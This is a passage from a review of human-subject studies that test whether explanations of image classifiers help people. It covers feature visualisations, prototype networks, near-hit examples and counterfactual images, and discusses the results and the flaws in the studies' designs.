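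The study involved 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of five main conditions. One group saw no reference images and was right 60% of the time. The group that saw preferred inputs scored 67% or 68% (the paper gives both figures). The other three groups saw real photographs, a mixture of photographs and preferred inputs, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. They scored between 66% and 67%. All four kinds of reference image helped, but none helped significantly more than the others.

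This control is necessary because people scored 60% even without references. They can do better than chance by assuming that a unit responds to the main object. Two rules that use no information about the unit were each right 63% of the time. One always chose the copy with the main object less covered, and the other chose the copy whose square hid the less varied area. Someone who saw only the 67% score would greatly overestimate how much the reference images had taught people.

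Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1% to 6% better than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. The results varied greatly between units, from below chance to very high. People also did better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation. A square of fixed size cannot neatly cover every feature, so more precise edits might show a larger benefit.

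### Better preferred inputs

Both studies used the Fourier method, so Fel and colleagues repeated the covering task with images from their own method, MACO. In a pilot with 42 people, the group that saw no preferred inputs still answered correctly 83% of the time. One of the two squares often fell on the background, and people could guess that covering the background mattered less. For the main study, Fel and colleagues instead placed that square on a different object or another part of the same object.

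The researchers recruited 191 people and assigned each to one of four groups. One group saw MACO images with the unimportant parts made transparent, one saw complete MACO images, one saw Fourier images, and one saw no preferred inputs. Each person judged 57 pairs, covering 19 classes in each of three networks. The researchers excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which left 174.

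Compared with seeing no preferred inputs, seeing MACO images with transparency roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and seeing them without transparency multiplied the odds by 2.5. Doubling the odds would take someone from being right 60% of the time to 75%. MACO images also helped significantly more than Fourier images, which did not help significantly more than no images. People found the vision transformer harder to predict than ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

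Better synthesis can therefore make preferred inputs more useful. The study does not show whether MACO images help as much as real photographs, because no group saw any photographs. It also tested only output units, each of which stands for a class such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognised a peacock in the preferred input could choose the copy in which the peacock was more visible. Internal units often have no familiar name, so the benefit may be smaller for them.

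### Nine networks and harder trials

Units might be easier to understand in larger networks, which have more of them and so may not have to use the same unit for several concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine networks, ranging from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million.

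The researchers used the original task with two different photographs and tested 767 units. They collected over 130,000 responses, and 76,000 passed their quality checks. With real photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, and no network was easier to understand than Inception-V1. People did not score higher on more accurate networks, or on networks whose decisions were more like people's.

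Photographs also helped people more than preferred inputs did for every network tested with both. The vision transformers were not tested with preferred inputs because the researchers could not make satisfactory ones. For the other networks, they adjusted the settings separately for each unit and made sure that the preferred inputs activated it at least as strongly as any photograph, so poorly chosen settings probably do not explain the photographs' advantage. Preferred inputs helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs still helped far more.

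The 80% score may overstate how well people understand these units, because the new photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range, where the choice is easiest. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs for ResNet-50 and a version trained in the same way as CLIP. In the first harder version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99% of ImageNet did. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with preferred inputs.

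People who have seen a unit's top images may thus recognise other top images without knowing how the unit responds to most photographs. The easy test also didn't show which units would remain predictable, because a high score on it did not reliably mean a small drop on harder photographs. The researchers checked whether the harder photographs might belong to a separate group that activates the unit for a different reason. They found no separate peak in the distribution of activations, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

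### Right answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants can sometimes choose correctly in the two-photograph test without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if all nine weakly activating references show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, a participant can choose the other one.

To measure how often this happens, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored about 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people). Both scores are significantly above chance. Because they differ, a score of 75%, for example, does not represent the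 same level of understanding for both networks.

In the nine-network comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting each network's own baseline reverses their order, with ResNet-50 23 percentage points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26. Another way to correct for the baseline is to divide each gain by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. This gives 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for ViT-B/32, or about 57% for both. The raw scores cannot rank the two networks, and the corrected scores do not clearly show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

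This weakens the finding about scale, which depends on comparing networks whose baselines may differ. It is less of a problem for the finding that photographs help more than preferred inputs. Participants still did better with photographs when their only reference was a single strongly activating image, so they could not use weakly activating references to eliminate an answer.

An untrained network can provide another baseline. In an experiment in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), participants matched groups of 24 photographs that activated the same channel very strongly or very weakly. The experiment included trained networks and an untrained one of the same design. If people match the untrained network's groups just as well, their success with the trained networks' groups doesn't show that training made the units understandable.

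### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In both, participants first saw a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. In one task, they then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

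The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders. To choose them, the researchers trained a simple ImageNet classifier on top of each network. For each of 559 photographs of different kinds of object, they selected the three features that mattered most to the classifier's prediction. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. Selecting features by importance is better than picking units at random, because many random units may hardly affect any prediction.

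To score a click, the program compares it with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels are below the mean, a click on a pixel that exceeds 85% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click on one that exceeds 35% scores 0.25. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance because it corresponds to the mean activation, but random clicks average 0.5 only if half of the pixels are below the mean. In this example they would average 0.4, so the scale is somewhat stricter for features confined to a small area.

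The researchers scored descriptions in two ways. "Plausibility" is the similarity that CLIP calculates between the description and the most active parts of the nine photographs. Descriptions of unrelated features score about 0.19, and the best descriptions score about 0.35. "Agreement" is the similarity that a language model calculates between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

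Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. ViT-S (the smallest of the six) and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

| Network | Localisation (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
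|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on localisation, plausibility and agreement. Newer networks are therefore not necessarily easier to understand, which fits the 2023 finding, though the tasks and units differed.

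People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. The differences in confidence are small, but they suggest that asking people whether they understand a feature is an unreliable way to measure understanding. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether features were interpretable. Such answers show whether people see a pattern in the pictures, but the feature may respond to a different one.

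### How far the comparison can be trusted

The localisation scores depend on the method that produced the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but its lead over DINOv3 (72.4) shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. CLIP scored 72.2, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP, to 69.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind with both methods, so the evidence against these two is much stronger than the evidence against foundation models in general.

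Participants may also have earned points by clicking on the main object. Such guesses helped people without references score 60% in the covering task, but the localisation task had no group that clicked without first seeing the explanation. ViT-B learned to label the objects in ImageNet photographs, and the test also used ImageNet photographs. If ViT-B's features lie on the main object more often than DINOv2's, guessing the main object would score higher for ViT-B.

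Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that might explain the differences between networks. Networks whose features were active in smaller areas had higher scores for localisation (rank correlation 0.91) and plausibility (0.99). A feature confined to a dog's ear is easier to point to and name than one spread over half the photograph. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures of understanding. Networks that represented broad similarities between objects in line with people's judgements also tended to score higher.

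These correlations rest on only six networks, which differ in many ways. The researchers measured how local the features are with the same kind of heatmap they used to score the clicks, so the link with localisation is partly a result of the method. The link with plausibility is better evidence, because CLIP scored the descriptions. A direct test of the explanation would be to train several copies of one network, varying only how strongly the training favours local features.

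The small number of networks also makes it hard to show that a relationship is absent. Colin and colleagues conclude that understandability is largely unrelated to performance because none of the correlations with performance was significant. But plausibility had a large negative correlation (−0.77) with accuracy at dividing a photograph into labelled regions. With only six networks, even a correlation this large can arise by chance, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a strong negative one.

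Finally, participants saw the MACO image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the study compares networks but cannot show which kind of picture helped. The MACO images may have added nothing to the photographs, or even confused people. Testing this would require separate groups that each saw only some of the material.

### From a unit to a decision

Someone who can predict a unit's activation still needs to know what the network does with that activation. Top-activating images alone may not show this, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cautions.

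A unit that strongly raises a class's score may still count against that class in the final decision if it raises a competing class's score more. Suppose a snow unit in ResNet-50's embedding has an activation of 4, and its weights are 0.5 for "ski resort" and 0.6 for "mountain". The unit adds 2.0 to the ski-resort score and 2.4 to the mountain score, so it favours "mountain" by 0.4, even though its top images might be full of ski slopes.

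The label also depends on many units together. On average, a photograph activates only 1% of units above their 99th percentile, or about 20 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50's embedding. Almost all the other activations are in the range where people predicted much less accurately in the harder trials. Each of these units may have little effect on the label, but their contributions can add up to more than the difference between the two highest class scores.

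Colin and colleagues came closer to explaining decisions by choosing features that mattered to a prediction. However, they asked people where each feature was active and what it represented, not which label the classifier would give. They also measured each feature's importance to the classifier they had trained on top of each network. A classifier that a hospital trains on DINOv2 may rely on different features.

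## Can people judge the classifier's individual decisions?

Someone who uses a classifier often has to decide whether to rely on the label it gave one image. When examples are shown beside the label, the person may like the explanation, become more willing to accept the label, or get better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Studies often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about another. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) call the goal "appropriate trust", because more trust is an improvement only when the classifier is right.

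The second and third effects are easy to confuse, as an invented case shows. Without an explanation, a person accepts 80% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones. With explanatory examples, the person accepts 90% and 65%. The person has become more trusting but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones, since the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 25. If only a third of the labels in the test are right, the share of correct judgements falls from 60% to 53%. If 85% are right, it rises from 76% to 82%. Because the same change in behaviour can look harmful in one test and helpful in another, it is best to report separately how often people accept right and wrong labels.

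### Liking an explanation

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar et al., 2020), crowdworkers compared methods for explaining classifiers of images, text, audio and sensor data. They preferred examples for everything except text. This is good evidence that people like examples, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong label. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) nevertheless lists this study among those in which examples made people more accurate.

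Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) also found in *HIVE* that people value explanations. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants, on two prototype networks and two kinds of heatmap. At the end, participants said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one with explanations. The average was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Participants also rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8, where 3 means fair and 4 means good, but lowered this to 3.5 after learning how well they had done.

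The closest direct comparison between typical examples of a class and near misses also measured opinions. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a network tries to recognise it. Some users saw other drawings of the object they had meant to draw, such as avocados. Others saw similar drawings from other classes, such as pears or potatoes.

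When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw examples of the intended class felt they understood the system better and considered it more capable. Examples from other classes did not always improve users' opinion of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised users. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, neither kind of example had an effect when the network recognised the drawing.

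The study does not show that near misses are the worse explanation. Someone who has drawn an avocado already knows that "pear" is a mistake, so the study could not test whether examples help people detect mistakes. It is also unclear why a failure should raise anyone's opinion of the network. The pears may have explained the failure better because they made the network look less capable.

### Accepting right and wrong predictions

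In one task, Kim and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its explanation, and asked whether the prediction was right. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation rather than on knowledge of birds.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
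| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |

ProtoPNet's prototypes did help a little. If half of the predictions were right, these rates would mean that participants judged about 60% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. For ProtoTree, the researchers also asked people to name the first step in the tree that they disagreed with. The result was 52.8%, not significantly better than guessing. People answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so their difficulty was apparently with the prototypes rather than with following a tree.

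Kim and colleagues describe the high acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust. However, the study had no group without explanations, because such a group would have had no basis for its answers with the names hidden. Some people may tend to answer "yes" anyway, so these figures alone don't show that the explanations caused the acceptance.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) provides better evidence of a causal effect. In two experiments with 349 people in total, showing similar past cases made people regard a classifier's mistakes as more correct. This may be because the similar cases are the most favourable evidence available for the wrong label. If a network mistakes a badly written 7 for a 1, for example, it retrieves the 1s that look most like that 7. People also trusted the classifier less once its error rate rose above about 4%.

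### Choosing one prediction out of four

Kim and colleagues designed their main task to reduce this bias. Participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. Because ProtoTree's full explanation, with up to ten steps, had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, participants saw only the tree's decisions before the last two steps. They then judged whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present in the photograph, and their answers led to one of four species.

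Both figures come only from photographs that the network had classified correctly. The correct answer was therefore always the network's choice, so the task did not test whether people can catch its mistakes. For GradCAM, the researchers tested both correctly and incorrectly classified photographs. Accuracy was 71.2% when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, which is about what guessing gives. ProtoPNet's accuracy might also be lower on misclassified photographs, but the researchers did not test this.

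The low scores may be due to the networks measuring similarity differently from how the participants judged it. Participants rated how much each prototype resembled the matching region of the photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's similarity scores.

The evidence for ProtoPNet is much weaker. Its rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was significant. In this analysis a negative value apparently means agreement, so both correlations are in the expected direction. The published p-values correspond to only about ten data points, too few to detect even a fairly strong relationship.

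### Objections to HIVE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise this design for several reasons. It covered only two part-prototype networks and one data set. It asked for fine-grained ratings, although people may disagree about what each point on a scale means. Its rectangular boxes could include areas the prototype does not respond to. It also sorted the prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, so participants did not see the numbers the network uses to compute its answer.

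The last objection is the most serious, because ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarities and people can't do that without the scores. But Kim and colleagues left out these details because their pilot studies suggested that lay people needed a simpler explanation. Showing the scores also lets participants pick the prediction with the highest numbers without looking at the pictures.

Davoodi and colleagues ran their own experiments with six part-prototype networks and three data sets: one of birds, one of cars, and one of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They replaced the rectangles with outlines of the most active area. One of the networks, TesNet, trains the prototypes of each class to point in different directions in the embedding space, so that they don't repeat one another. The table gives results for four of the networks.

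| Network | Prototypes that people found acceptable | Matches that people found similar | Network's choice guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People could usually recognise what TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes showed, but for every network they judged fewer than half of the matches to be similar. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding about similarity, in a test that didn't use the rectangles or the rating scale.

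Davoodi and colleagues also explained why a network can be accurate even though its matches look wrong. TesNet correctly classified about 88% of the photographs of cats, dogs and their relatives with a single prototype for each of the seven classes, yet the matching regions hardly resembled the prototypes. A photograph gets the right label as long as the right prototype is closer than the others. If the distance is 9 to the "fox" prototype and 10 to every other prototype, the label is "fox", even though the photograph is not close to any of them. But a match suggests to a viewer that the two regions look alike.

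The high figures in the last column, up to 96.0%, do not contradict HIVE, because they come from a different task. Participants saw the ten most active prototypes, each with its relative similarity and a number standing for its class, and guessed which class the network had chosen, whether or not it was right. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 14, a participant can answer "14" without looking at the pictures. The results therefore show that people understand how the network combines its matches, but not that they can judge whether the matches make sense.

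The researchers also left out every photograph that the network would have labelled differently using only the ten prototypes. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds stayed the same with ten prototypes. Participants saw three class numbers beside each of ProtoPool's shared prototypes, and even on the remaining photographs they guessed the network's choice less than half of the time.

### Near hits for everyday objects and dog breeds

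*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested near hits on an ordinary ResNet-34, which, like most classifiers, has no built-in prototypes. Participants saw a photograph, the network's label for it, the network's confidence and, in most groups, one kind of explanation. They then said whether the label was right. One group's explanation was the three training photographs from the predicted class that were nearest to the input in the network's last convolutional layer. After quality checks, the study had 161 lay participants for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

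Before every question, all participants, including the group without explanations, also saw a short definition of the predicted label and three random training photographs that the network had correctly given that label with high confidence. These typical images of the class are global examples. Because everyone saw them, the study measures what local examples add for people who have already seen global ones, and it can't show whether the global ones were useful.

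A third of the test images were ordinary photographs that the network labelled correctly, a third were ordinary photographs that it mislabelled, and a third were adversarial examples, which it also mislabelled.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal-perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
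| Confidence and three near hits | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People did significantly better with near hits than with GradCAM on ImageNet, but on the dogs they did significantly worse with near hits than with the confidence alone. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on the dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues then left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in practice. They compared the groups with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. For dogs, this rule was right 81.1% of the time. People shown near hits were right 82.9% of the time, and every other group did worse than the rule. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people shown only the network's confidence were right 84.8% of the time. People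 shown near hits scored about 4 points higher than that.

Near hits for dogs were therefore harmful in one analysis and the best explanation in the other. As the invented example at the start of this section suggests, one reason may be that nearly all the explanations made people accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right and hurts when most are wrong. In the real mix of dog photographs, 71% are easy cases, which the network labels correctly and confidently.

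But greater acceptance is probably not the only reason. When the researchers averaged the results over six equally large groups of ordinary photographs, three with right labels and three with wrong ones, near hits were still 2.7 points ahead of the other methods.

Near hits seem to help most when people can see the relevant difference. When the network labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, people could reject the label because the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked. Near hits could also confirm a correct label. When African hunting dogs were partly hidden in a photograph, clear pictures of the species showed people that the label was right. But when the network confused two similar breeds, such as a Bernese mountain dog and a Gordon setter, the near hits looked almost the same as the input, and lay people tended to accept the wrong label.

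Knowing how the explanations work did not seem to help much. Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision took the ImageNet test. The six who saw near hits scored 76.7%, about the same as lay people, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps scored 68.0%. With so few people, this difference is only weak evidence, and no experts took the test without an explanation.

### Marking the parts that match

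A near hit chosen for an ordinary ResNet played no direct part in the decision. For their 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues instead built classifiers that use near hits to choose the label. The simplest, kNN, finds the 20 training images whose embeddings are closest to the input's and returns the most common label among them. If 12 of the 20 show an ibex, the label is "ibex" and the displayed confidence is 60%.

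Two further classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, re-rank the 50 closest images by the similarity of only five pairs of matching patches, then choose the most common label among the new top 20. This can stop the background from deciding the label. For example, kNN labelled an ibex against a cloudy sky "parachute" because parachute photographs have similar skies, while CHM-Corr matched parts of the animal and labelled it correctly.

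Participants saw up to five near hits from the predicted class. With EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, boxes marked the five matching patches in each near hit. Two more groups saw the same images without the boxes. Another group saw a ResNet-50's labels without any explanation. Each group had about 60 people per data set, and half of the labels were wrong.

| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
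| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| kNN, near hits | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr, near hits without boxes | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, near hits with boxes | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr, near hits without boxes | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr, near hits with boxes | 77.2% | 69.7% |

On ImageNet, people did best without any explanation, which seems to contradict the 2021 study. However, each classifier makes different mistakes, and the participants judged different photographs, so ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to notice. The 2021 study is better evidence on whether near hits help with everyday objects, because all of its groups judged the same network.

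The comparison between boxes and no boxes is the most reliable part of the 2022 study, because the classifier and the pictures stayed the same. On birds, the boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr, both significant differences. On ImageNet, they made no significant difference. People can probably see why two photographs both show a toaster, but may need help to notice which part of a sparrow to compare. The feature-highlighting study described earlier is consistent with this.

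For the birds, the published figures also allow us to separate the acceptance of right and wrong labels:

| Classifier and explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31.1 |
| kNN, near hits | 96.3% | 66.8% | 29.5 |
| EMD-Corr, near hits with boxes | 84.9% | 49.7% | 35.2 |
| CHM-Corr, near hits with boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39.4 |

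With plain near hits, people accepted nearly every right label but also two thirds of the wrong ones. This resembles the effect in *Play MNIST For Me!*, although here the comparison is between different classifiers. With the boxes, people rejected more right labels and more wrong ones, but most of the additional rejections were of wrong labels.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Images chosen by matching patches vary more than images chosen by overall similarity, so some give the viewer evidence against the label. A box on an irrelevant patch of background can also make people doubt the decision. If the second reason is correct, the boxes helped partly by showing the classifier's weaknesses, which would not lead people to rate the explanation higher in a preference study.

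Even the best group accepted almost half of the wrong bird labels. Someone who can't tell two species apart may not recognise the feature that distinguishes them, even when a box surrounds it.

### Leaving only the difficult cases to people

In practice, people don't have time to check every label, so Nguyen and colleagues also calculated what happens if the classifier makes the decision for images it is confident about and people judge the rest.

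| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet: classifier alone | ImageNet: with people | Birds: classifier alone | Birds: with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 86.1% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| kNN, near hits | 86.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| EMD-Corr, near hits with boxes | 85.9% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| CHM-Corr, near hits with boxes | 85.4% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 86.3% |

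People improved the results by an average of 2.1 points on ImageNet but by almost nothing on birds. Similarly, in the 2021 study, people helped more with everyday objects than with dog breeds. Lay people know what a parachute looks like and can correct a network that gets it wrong, but they can help little with sparrows. Bird experts might do much better, but neither study tested them.

On ImageNet, people improved ResNet-50's results without an explanation as much as they improved CHM-Corr's with boxes, so the gain did not depend on the explanation. On birds, the boxes gave CHM-Corr a gain of 0.8 points, but it was the least accurate classifier to begin with. The most accurate combination on both data sets was the ordinary ResNet-50 with people who saw only its label and confidence.

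## Can people find the classifier's biases or learn its distinctions?

A classifier's bias shows up across many images, so people may notice it even if they can't tell whether a single label is right. To test this, researchers need a classifier whose biases they know. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) built one for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* They created Two4Two, a dataset of pictures of two invented animals with planted biases, and trained a network to tell the animals apart.

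### Two invented animals

The animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each consist of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. They differ only in how far out one pair of legs is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A Peeky has a value of at most 0.52 and a Stretchy a value of at least 0.48. Between 0.48 and 0.52, both animals are equally likely, so a network must use clues other than the legs to do better than guessing.

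Sixt and colleagues planted two such clues. The first was colour. When the legs were ambiguous, colour helped to tell the two classes apart, because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The second was the shape of the blocks. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies had mostly round ones, but in ambiguous cases shape had no connection with the class. Shape therefore added nothing to what the legs showed, though a network could still learn to use it. Background colour and posture had no connection with the class.

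Nobody has seen these two animals before, so participants can't rely on prior knowledge, as they can with birds or dogs. Participants can also learn to tell the two animals apart within minutes.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A network may not learn every bias in its training data. Sixt and colleagues tested what this network had learned by making pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute and comparing its outputs.

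| Attribute changed | Labels changed | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation to the side | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

R² measures how well a straight line predicts the change in score from the change in the attribute. It is close to 1 if making the animal redder by a certain amount always moves the score by about the same amount in the same direction, and close to 0 if the score is as likely to rise as to fall.

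The study counted legs, colour and shape as relevant to the network, and background and posture as irrelevant. Only R² clearly supports this division. Rotating the animal changed the score more than changing the shape of its blocks did. R² can miss a consistent effect that doesn't follow a straight line, such as the score falling whenever the animal turns away from the viewer in either direction. "Irrelevant" means that an attribute does not shift the score steadily towards one animal, so a participant who called posture relevant was not entirely wrong.

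### Fifty pictures in a grid

The baseline in this study was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by score into five columns, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. Anyone who can run a classifier can make such a grid, so a more elaborate explanation is worth making only if people learn more from it than from the grid.

A second group saw a grid of counterfactual images. Each row showed one animal, which changed from column to column as the program used the invertible network described earlier to move its score from one class to the other. A third group saw concept-based explanations, in which a program splits the network's activations into recurring patterns, called concepts, and highlights where each one occurs in a few example images. Sixt and colleagues showed the five concepts that correlated most with the score, although the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34.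 All three groups saw the same number of pictures and judged the same network, which labelled 96.7% of test images correctly.

The participants were online workers with academic degrees. They watched three short videos, had to pass comprehension tests, and then decided whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the network. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

A preliminary study tested whether the sorted grid left room for improvement. Of 43 participants, 86.0% recognised that the legs mattered, but only 48.8% recognised that colour did.

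### What participants found

The main study had 240 participants, 80 in each group. The researchers excluded 48 whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | People | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
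| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactual images did not help significantly more than the sorted grid (p = 0.44). Their small lead may be partly due to the exclusions, which removed 18 people from the counterfactual group but only 9 from the grid group. If an explanation confuses people and the most confused are excluded, the remaining participants will do better than typical users would.

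People who saw concepts scored about 32%, much worse than guessing. (The paper's text gives 31.7%, but the average over the five attributes is 32.2%.) More than half thought the legs were irrelevant, and 81% thought the background was relevant, so the explanations misled them. Their written answers suggest this was because many expected the program to highlight only the relevant part, such as the legs, when it often highlighted the whole animal. Highlighting the whole animal also can't show whether its colour, shape or posture matters, because all three occupy the same area.

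The results for counterfactual images and the grid differ more on individual attributes. Counterfactual images helped people recognise the importance of the legs and the colour, but made them worse at judging the background. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. However, Sixt and colleagues had preregistered only the overall comparisons, so another study should confirm these differences. The answers for shape and posture hardly changed, so the counterfactual images did not simply make people answer "relevant" more often.

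The colour bias is hard to spot in the sorted grid because the pictures differ in every attribute at once, and red animals are only somewhat more common at one end. Many participants expected every picture to fit a rule. One argued that colour could not matter because both animals could be blue, and most people who reasoned like this missed the bias. In a row of counterfactual images, the other irrelevant attributes stay almost the same, so a change from blue to red is much easier to see.

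In pilot studies, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so finding a bias may not stop people from using a model.

### Why some people blamed the background

The background changed very little in the counterfactual images. To measure this, Sixt and colleagues trained another network to estimate the attributes of an image on scales from about 0 to 1. Along a row, the legs' position changed by 0.66 on average, the shape by 0.62, the colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045.

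In their written answers, 29 people said they saw no change in the background, while 21 noticed one. Nine of those 21 thought it was too slight to matter, but the other 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Of the 62 people in this group, 13 got the background wrong, so these 12 account for nearly all of the mistakes.

The nine participants and the twelve saw the same kind of change but drew opposite conclusions, because they had no guidance on how large a change had to be to count. The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much an attribute affects the label. The shape of the blocks changed almost as much as the legs did, yet changing the legs alone flipped the label more than ten times as often as changing the shape alone. Showing each attribute's flip rate next to the pictures would help.

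### Identifying planted faults from synthetic images

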